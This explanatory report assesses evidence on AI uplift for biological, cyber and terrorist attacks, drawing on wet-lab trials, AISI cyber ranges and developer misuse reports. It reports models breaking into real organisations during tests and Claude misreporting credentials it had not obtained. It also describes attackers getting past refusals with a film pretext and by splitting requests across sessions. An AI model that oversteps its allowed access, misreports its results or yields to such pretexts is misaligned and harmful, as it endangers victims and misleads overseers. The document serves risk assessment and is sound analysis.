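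People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. (In Active Site's summary, which divides the work differently, the figure is 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at every step, so a group that starts ahead will often stay ahead. The AI group fell behind at the last step in assembling DNA, which an attacker would have to complete to succeed.

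Accounts of the trial differ on whether AI gave people a statistically significant advantage in growing cells, and both versions come from the paper. Among all 153 participants, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The P value, here the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference, was 0.059, just above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, and the P value was 0.025, which is below the threshold.

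The result for all participants is more reliable, because excluding dropouts can upset the balance created by random assignment. Here 64 people stayed in each group, which makes a serious imbalance less likely. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. AI probably helped with this task, but the evidence is not conclusive.

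More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells within eight weeks. This counts against the objection from tacit knowledge, because growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether the cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that text can only describe. Beginners may therefore have had access to some tacit knowledge before chatbots existed.

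The trial was easier than a real attempt would be in several ways. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the DNA work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study at home, ask another person for help, or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

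### Bad hands or bad advice?

A better chatbot may not help novices much if they fail because they lack manual skill, but the next model may change the result if they fail because the chatbot gives them wrong answers. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

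In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with others at SecureBio and RAND, examined this explanation for the task of assembling DNA (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely at a computer, where a model should be most useful.

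Sixty people requested materials for assembling the DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which materials each person used in the final attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong ones and four more had used the right ones with the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 assembled the DNA, which made it look as if the other 44 had failed at the hands-on work.

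Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not succeed however skilled they were. Without them, the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. The second improvement would help novices who do not know the right terms.

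These findings weaken the tacit-knowledge explanation but don't rule it out. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more able than the rest, in which case their 41% success rate is too high an estimate for everyone else.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a perfect adviser had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would then have assembled the DNA, compared with 18% in the internet group, an uplift of about 1.8. That is much higher than in the actual trial, where the AI group did slightly worse, but only about half the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured on tasks done at a computer. The uplift from a newer model might be higher if it also helped people work out why an experiment failed, or lower if the people who needed to be given a plan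 were worse at carrying it out.

Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find greater uplift. That seems likely for tasks that depend on making the right choices at a computer. But their evidence about the newer models concerns only the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet studied novices trying to follow it.

### Trials with trained biologists

AI developers have run their own trials with more highly trained people and published the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from 2026, covers two such trials. In the first, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was difficult to work with, but the method was already in the scientific literature.

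Six of the biologists had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had a version of Mythos Preview with its refusals removed. Each had 16 hours. Anthropic scored the plans and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each contained. Any one of them would have ruined the procedure.

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet. Secondary accounts give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but the written results in the system card say only that the difference was significant. The plans written with Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and the best plan contained two. Anthropic had decided it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be far from a working virus, because the laboratory work is difficult for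 experts too.

The groups were so small that modest differences between models mean little. Biologists using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. The newer model is unlikely to have given worse advice. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and chance alone can shift the average of ten people.

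Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write plans by itself, with additional software tools. In five attempts, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Like Zhang and colleagues' novices, the biologists seem to have contributed little to the written result. If a doctorate adds so little to a written plan, such plans are a poor measure of how much more dangerous an expert with AI would be than a novice with AI, a difference that would appear mainly in the laboratory.

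In the second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a catastrophic biological scenario. External experts judged that no plan was both highly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on unworkable ideas instead of challenging them. Anthropic separately asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model and rate its uplift from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. A rating of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

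Models can also mislead people with training. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, graduate-trained biologists tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those who used models did slightly worse than those who did not, partly because of false statements by the models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

By June 2026, Anthropic had become more worried, writing that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic is assessing its own product, so outsiders have reason to want independent trials, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a finding that could force it to restrict sales.

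### Are novices or experts the right people to test?

One reason to test novices is that there are many of them, so AI could enlarge the group of possible attackers most by helping them. Another is that few novices succeed without help, so a large effect of AI would be easy to see. Some of Anthropic's specialists found that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, which fits the case for testing novices. But one of them warned that people may only have this impression because they miss errors outside their own field.

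AI may help experts more than novices, because someone with training can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason why their result differs from reports of AI speeding up the work of trained scientists. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', although neither gain was statistically significant. The risk-chain model also gives more weight to capable attackers when an attack has many steps.

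If this view is right, trials with novices would detect the danger late. AI could make trained people considerably more dangerous while beginners continued to fail, and a reassuring result like Active Site's would not reveal it. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI's effect on participants' success in growing cells depended on their experience and found no sign that it did. However, nearly everyone in the trial had very little experience, so this finding provides almost no evidence about experts.

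Experts are harder to test because they are scarce and expensive, and their skills vary so widely that a trial would need many of them. A trial that records only success or failure also cannot detect uplift in a specialist who would succeed without AI, so researchers would have to measure time saved or set much harder tasks. Biologists from a neighbouring field, similar to the people Anthropic recruited for its written trials, avoid part of this problem because they still have something to learn from a model.

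No published wet-lab trial has compared trained biologists with and without AI, or tested people using 2026 models. The newest models in Active Site's trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had them only for the last weeks. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had improved a standard method for joining DNA, so models can contribute to physical experiments, but that work did not compare people with and without the model.

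Trials are slow compared with the pace at which models improve. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial. The main obstacle was finding people able to run such a study, ahead of cost. METR expects later trials to go faster because the researchers have learned how to do them. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models improve, and thinks the method could be extended to people with more training, such as PhD students.

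Even a clearly positive result in a repeat of the trial would not show how much the danger had grown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about a hypothetical result, but it is plausible that the risk would grow less than novices' success, since an attacker must do much more than complete the tasks in the trial.

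## How much does AI help attackers break into computer systems?

Hacking involves almost no manual work, so the lack of hands-on skill that stopped some of the novices in Active Site's laboratory matters much less. A model connected to ordinary software can carry out an attack itself, read the error messages and try again within seconds. Researchers can test this ability more directly than in biology, because a model can attack a simulated company network without hurting anyone. Models from 2026 have taken over such networks unaided, and spies and criminals have used AI in real intrusions. Whether this makes a catastrophe more likely depends on what attackers can do once they are inside a system.

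### An attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

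Over 32 steps, a modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step can look like a sudden leap in the final result. If the steps were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing each one would finish about one attempt in 30. With a 96% chance it would finish more than one in four, and with 98% about half. The real steps are not independent, though, and a model can often retry one that fails.

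AISI has published results for three ranges, as it calls these simulated networks:

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
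| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance, since each round had only ten attempts. The broader trend is clearer in AISI's estimates of the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

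The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company. It has no security staff and little defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. The planted weaknesses also guarantee a way through, which a real attacker can't count on.

### A network with no planted way in

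AISI spent five months building Zero Energy to remove some of these advantages. The range has stronger access controls and automated protection on its machines, and its designers did not plant a route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either. AISI had not expected any public model to solve the range in 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it in every completed run.

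Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Some news reports give a time of just over five hours, but that was the fastest run. Neither model had instructions beyond the goal. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

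The test had several flaws. A badly configured router exposed internal systems that AISI had meant to block, so the models started partly inside the network, although without any passwords. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. No security team was watching the network, which was also smaller and tidier than a real company's and had no cloud services or actual users.

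Even so, AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the results. The models could be more capable than the test revealed and still fail against an alert security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks the newest models can probably breach some British organisations by themselves.

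AISI tested the models without human attackers, so it did not measure uplift. However, the models' solo performance indicates how much they could help a novice. Someone who could not have attacked Zero Energy at all would succeed by starting the model and waiting, provided they could obtain it without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off. An expert would mostly save time and money.

### Spies, extortionists and a lone activist

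In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used its model Claude, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and built a system that used Claude to hack them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while the attackers made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. They broke into a few of the targets and stole data. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

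Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how this way of working spread to other attackers. One case involves espionage that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The operators chose the targets and adjusted their automated system's instructions. AI researched victims, prepared deceptive emails, ran parts of the intrusions and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also kept altering the group's malicious software until security products no longer recognised it.

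The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took mail records from at least eight organisations and technical material from makers of military drones and their parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The losses could matter a great deal in a war, but the group's purpose was to gather information, which gave it good reason to leave its victims' systems working.

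The extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a loose criminal group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. They often gave the AI only a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen password, and handled the extortion and sales themselves. The AI explored the victims' systems, then wrote and ran programs to copy the data. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

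The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. They broke into a software company and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. They also gained access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

Anthropic judges how much AI helped in these cases by speed, scale and depth, and concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. But Anthropic is assessing its own product without a comparison group, and it says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts and Russian intelligence was already experienced in espionage, so both cases are better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it creates new attackers.

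A more telling example is a French-speaking political activist who, working alone, targeted 42 European political organisations, media outlets and related bodies and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then used tens of millions of stolen records to build a searchable website that exposed people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic believes such a campaign would until recently have required a team. That is plausible, but it depends on how skilled the activist already was.

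The NCSC's observations support the idea that AI mainly saves labour. It has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combine free security-testing software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. According to the NCSC, the attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploit no new weaknesses, and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

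Such attacks may extend beyond familiar weaknesses. Anthropic found that the activist had used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI search continuously for unknown flaws, and one of its searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they provide little evidence of what attackers could do with a system like GPT-6.2 Astra.

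Some of the most capable models have broken into real organisations without any human attacker. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These were malfunctions, not misuse, but they show that such models can break into live systems as well as simulated ones.

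### Estimating the added harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to calculate how much AI adds to the damage from hacking. They chose nine attack scenarios and used the same formula for each:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

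Murray and colleagues modelled each attack as a chain of stages, as Sandberg and Nelson did for biological attacks. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, to define the stages, and gave each stage a probability, from which they calculated the attack's chance of success. They based the probabilities for attackers without AI on past incidents and threat intelligence, and had an expert review each scenario.

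They then estimated how the figures would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which let them cover all nine scenarios. Each estimate included a range as well as a best guess. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them together, producing a spread of possible damage instead of a single number.

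As an invented example, suppose that 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to roughly $51 million. Small gains multiply here as they did in Walsh's estimate for biology.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of 2025 than without AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The estimated damage was significantly higher still with a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in the two tests. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, which conflicts with Anthropic's view that AI has made them more evenly matched.

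In the other two scenarios, the expected damage was no higher with AI. Under the formula, AI can even hinder attackers. If the 100 attackers in the example doubled their attempts, but unreliable AI cut their success rate from 5% to 2%, the damage would fall from $10 million to $8 million. The false passwords in the 2025 espionage campaign show how that could happen, since an attacker who trusts such results wastes time and may alert the victim.

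Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift than the human ones. The estimates for 2025 are also out of date because AI models have advanced so far since. Their model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. One of these is how many people would attack if hacking became easier, which cannot be determined by testing AI models.

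### From intrusion to catastrophe

The NotPetya cyberattack, the usual measure of how costly such attacks can be, involved no modern AI. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the malicious software through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself between computers, made their data unusable, and soon reached companies far outside Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

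That is ten times the billion-dollar threshold in Senate Bill 53, although much of the cost was lost business, which might not count as property damage under the statute. The known harm was financial, even though some hospitals were affected. The statute's other threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To reach it, attackers would probably have to disable something that keeps people alive, such as hospitals or a region's electricity, for longer than the backups last.

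NotPetya did so much damage because it reached many victims at once and destroyed what they needed to recover. Attackers now use AI in operations with some of the same features. The ShinyHunters affiliates reached hundreds of organisations through a single supplier, as the Russian hackers had done with the accounting program. The French-speaking activist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. Neither operation combined wide reach with destruction. Criminals who want a ransom usually need a victim that can still pay, but a group that wanted destruction for its own sake could use the same access to destroy victims' systems.

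Damage to physical equipment is harder to assess. Mythos Preview's success on the Cooling Tower range suggests that models can attack at least a simplified industrial control system. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but a criminal's claim during extortion is weak evidence. British meat suppliers reported that their fridges had warmed up overnight after hacks on supermarket software, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Nobody has publicly established that AI played a part.

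A November 2026 attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions shows how an intrusion can stop short of disaster. The department took several services offline but kept paying pensions and benefits to millions of people. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating this as a completed forensic finding. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in an extortion attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack would be serious but not necessarily catastrophic.

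An attack on NotPetya's scale has so far required a state's resources. AI would change the risk most if it let a small group that wants to cause destruction carry out such an attack. Self-spreading software is the closest equivalent in computing to a contagious pathogen, because a single release can cause widespread damage. No published test has measured whether AI would help a small group create it.

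### Do defenders gain first?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them before anyone exploits them. Unlike doctors facing a new virus, a software company can write one repair and send it to every customer. In a contest organised by DARPA, an American military research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws automatically. By August 2025 the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier, they had found 37%.

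That is impressive for automated repair, but it left 27 of the 70 flaws open, and an attacker may need only one. The cost of finding flaws has also fallen faster than the cost of deciding which to fix. When AISI used AI to examine one of its own systems, one model found a serious attack route that an ordinary user could take to reach other people's data, for less than £150 in computing costs. But AI also produced so many reports on the system's source code that AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important ones.

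Attackers and defenders can both use a newly discovered flaw. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and developed a working attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* omits the details because some of the flaws the model found may remain in systems in use. Publishing a repair also reveals where the flaw was, and Anthropic has seen criminals race to exploit such flaws before everyone installs the update. An organisation that updates late may therefore be worse off when other people's defences improve.

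Developers can give defenders a head start by letting trusted organisations use a model before it is widely available. How long that head start lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the best open-weight models matched closed models that were four to five months older on AISI's narrower cyber tasks, but were further behind on the simulated networks. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the ability that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy.

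Large software companies may be able to search their own code for flaws within a few months, so they will probably gain from AI before most attackers do. Hospitals and water companies are likely to need longer to replace equipment that can no longer receive updates, and will probably be exposed to attacks before they gain much. This is an inference from how long each task takes, since no study has yet compared attackers and defenders using the same models on the same live systems.

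Better software would also not stop many attacks, because an intruder can still log in with an employee's password even if a model has found every flaw in a program. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started through one of four familiar routes, which include deceptive emails and the misuse of genuine accounts, according to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

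## Have terrorists and weapons makers used AI?

In publicly documented cases outside hacking, people have used AI to plan bombings, fight a guerrilla war and write software for missiles. Scientists have also used AI for research that could help someone make biological weapons. None of the well-documented cases involves a completed biological or chemical attack.

Police can fairly easily establish that an attacker used AI by reading the suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Establishing what difference the AI made is much harder, because nobody can rerun the attack without it. As more people use chatbots routinely, more attackers will have used one, even if they learned nothing from it that they could not have found with a search engine.

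### Lone attackers and small cells

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against extremists' use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links these cases to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, though some or all of the victims might have died even if the attackers had not used AI. The total for all the cases is not far above the threshold of 50 deaths that California's statute sets for a single incident.

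In January 2025 a man blew up a car outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died. According to *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, police described it as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The man was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably already knew more about explosives than most people before using ChatGPT.

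Four months later, a man who opposed bringing people into the world bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused another man of sending him materials to make them.

The evidence from two other cases is thinner. In April 2025 Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a mosque in Vienna. According to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, police found ChatGPT conversations full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Indian prosecutors say the main suspect in a November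 2025 bombing in Delhi learned how to make an explosive device from YouTube and ChatGPT. Even if this is accurate, it is unclear how much he learned from ChatGPT and how much from the videos.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI is a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Former members told her that both main factions used AI to plan attacks, design explosives, protect their communications and review missions afterwards. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that fighters asked AI about practical problems, such as how to cross defensive trenches.

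One faction, the Islamic State West Africa Province, apparently received organised training. Eurasia Review's *AI-Enhanced Terrorism Already Showing Up In Nigeria* reports that the Islamic State's central leadership sent instructors from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere, who brought encrypted laptops, set up subscriptions and gave commanders daily advice. A commander told Juelich that well-trained members got around a chatbot's refusals by saying they needed the information for something like a film. Juelich estimates that the faction started using AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

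These findings conflict with the common view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mostly for propaganda. But the study is based primarily on 57 interviews with 27 people (Mohammed, 2026, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*), not on chat records or seized devices. Former fighters may exaggerate or repeat what they heard from others. The accounts cover both factions, so they are unlikely to be entirely invented, but they don't show that AI made the attacks more deadly. Showing that would require comparing attacks planned with AI to similar ones planned without it.

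Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, says in Eurasia Review that the study supports his own finding that AI is more likely to improve groups' existing abilities than to produce new kinds of attack. Boko Haram had years of experience with ambushes and bombs before chatbots existed. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other branches of the Islamic State, because the leadership spreads techniques across its network. This inference is reasonable, but she interviewed only former members of the Nigerian group.

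Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told the German broadcaster DW that extremists share prompts on the messaging app Telegram and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters asking one another which chatbots would help with explosives or drone software. They saw much more discussion of such projects than evidence that anyone had carried them out.

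### Missile software in Yemen

Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of many of the hacking cases, also describes six operations in which people used Claude for conventional weapons or for the intelligence and supplies that weapons programmes need. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Anthropic does not name the group, but *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times report by Volz, says the context points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in northern Yemen.

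The group used Claude instead of human programmers to write software that steers a missile and keeps it stable in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single conversation would reveal the project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

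The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

This is the clearest public case of a violent group trying to build an advanced weapon with a hosted model. A developer's records are good evidence of what people asked for, but much weaker evidence of what they built. Claude seems mainly to have saved labour. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons-development cases, including the Yemeni group, already had the hardware and relevant expertise. Still, an isolated armed movement may find it hard to recruit skilled programmers, and a model that does their work could remove a real obstacle.

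A small Russian freelance team used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that were meant to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team got as far as simulations and tests on real circuit boards. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic links to Chinese military research institutions, used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences, and at one point changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Such work looks more like ordinary arms development than terrorism, but it shows that people in countries Anthropic does not serve have used its models for weapons.

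### Research that might be hostile

Anthropic also describes five biological cases, but it could not tell whether the research in any of them was hostile. The people involved were working scientists, and the company writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
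|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Edited research documents | Blocked an earlier request for help with a grant application |
| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Let it through, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
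| Animal venoms, as painkillers and other drugs | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a program to optimise them | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the computer work and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

Each project could have had a peaceful purpose. Recognising a dangerous flu strain early and creating one both require knowing which changes make it dangerous. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

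The users hid their location because Anthropic does not serve their countries, so their secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem. A scientist there who wanted to cure a disease would also have had to hide their location. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking this regional rule. Two other details suggest bad intent more strongly. The chikungunya project, which aimed to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, was due to take place at a military research institute. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

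Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in the same article that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. Klein's more cautious statement fits the published evidence better. Weber bases his concern on more than these five cases, though. He says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons.

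It is also unclear how much Claude helped. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help and limited uplift. The poxvirus grant application shows that a model can save an expert days of writing, but not that it can help carry out an experiment. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not claim that a biological attack aided by Claude is imminent.

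If any of the five projects was hostile, it was probably part of a state programme with trained staff and real laboratories. None of the five looks like the work of the lone novice in the standard argument. They look more like the work of trained people, a group that researchers have studied least, although the trials in biology suggest that AI may help it most.

### The case for expecting little change

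Sceptical terrorism researchers argue that terrorists prefer weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. The Provisional IRA, for example, made bombs in the 1970s with a pocket timer sold to remind drivers about parking meters. A failed experiment costs a terrorist group money and may lead the police to its members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

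Sceptics argue that many of the feared uses of AI are still hypothetical. Researchers have described many scenarios in which a chatbot helps terrorists invent a new weapon, but have little evidence that anyone has made a weapon this way. Sceptics also point to earlier false alarms. Politicians warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and later of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, while terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles.

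The argument is convincing about exotic weapons but much less so about chatbots, which are themselves cheap, easy to use and available almost everywhere. A group that avoids risky technology may still ask a chatbot how to repair a machine gun. The evidence from Nigeria, which appeared in July 2026, suggests that this has happened. Sceptics who wrote before then could not have considered it.

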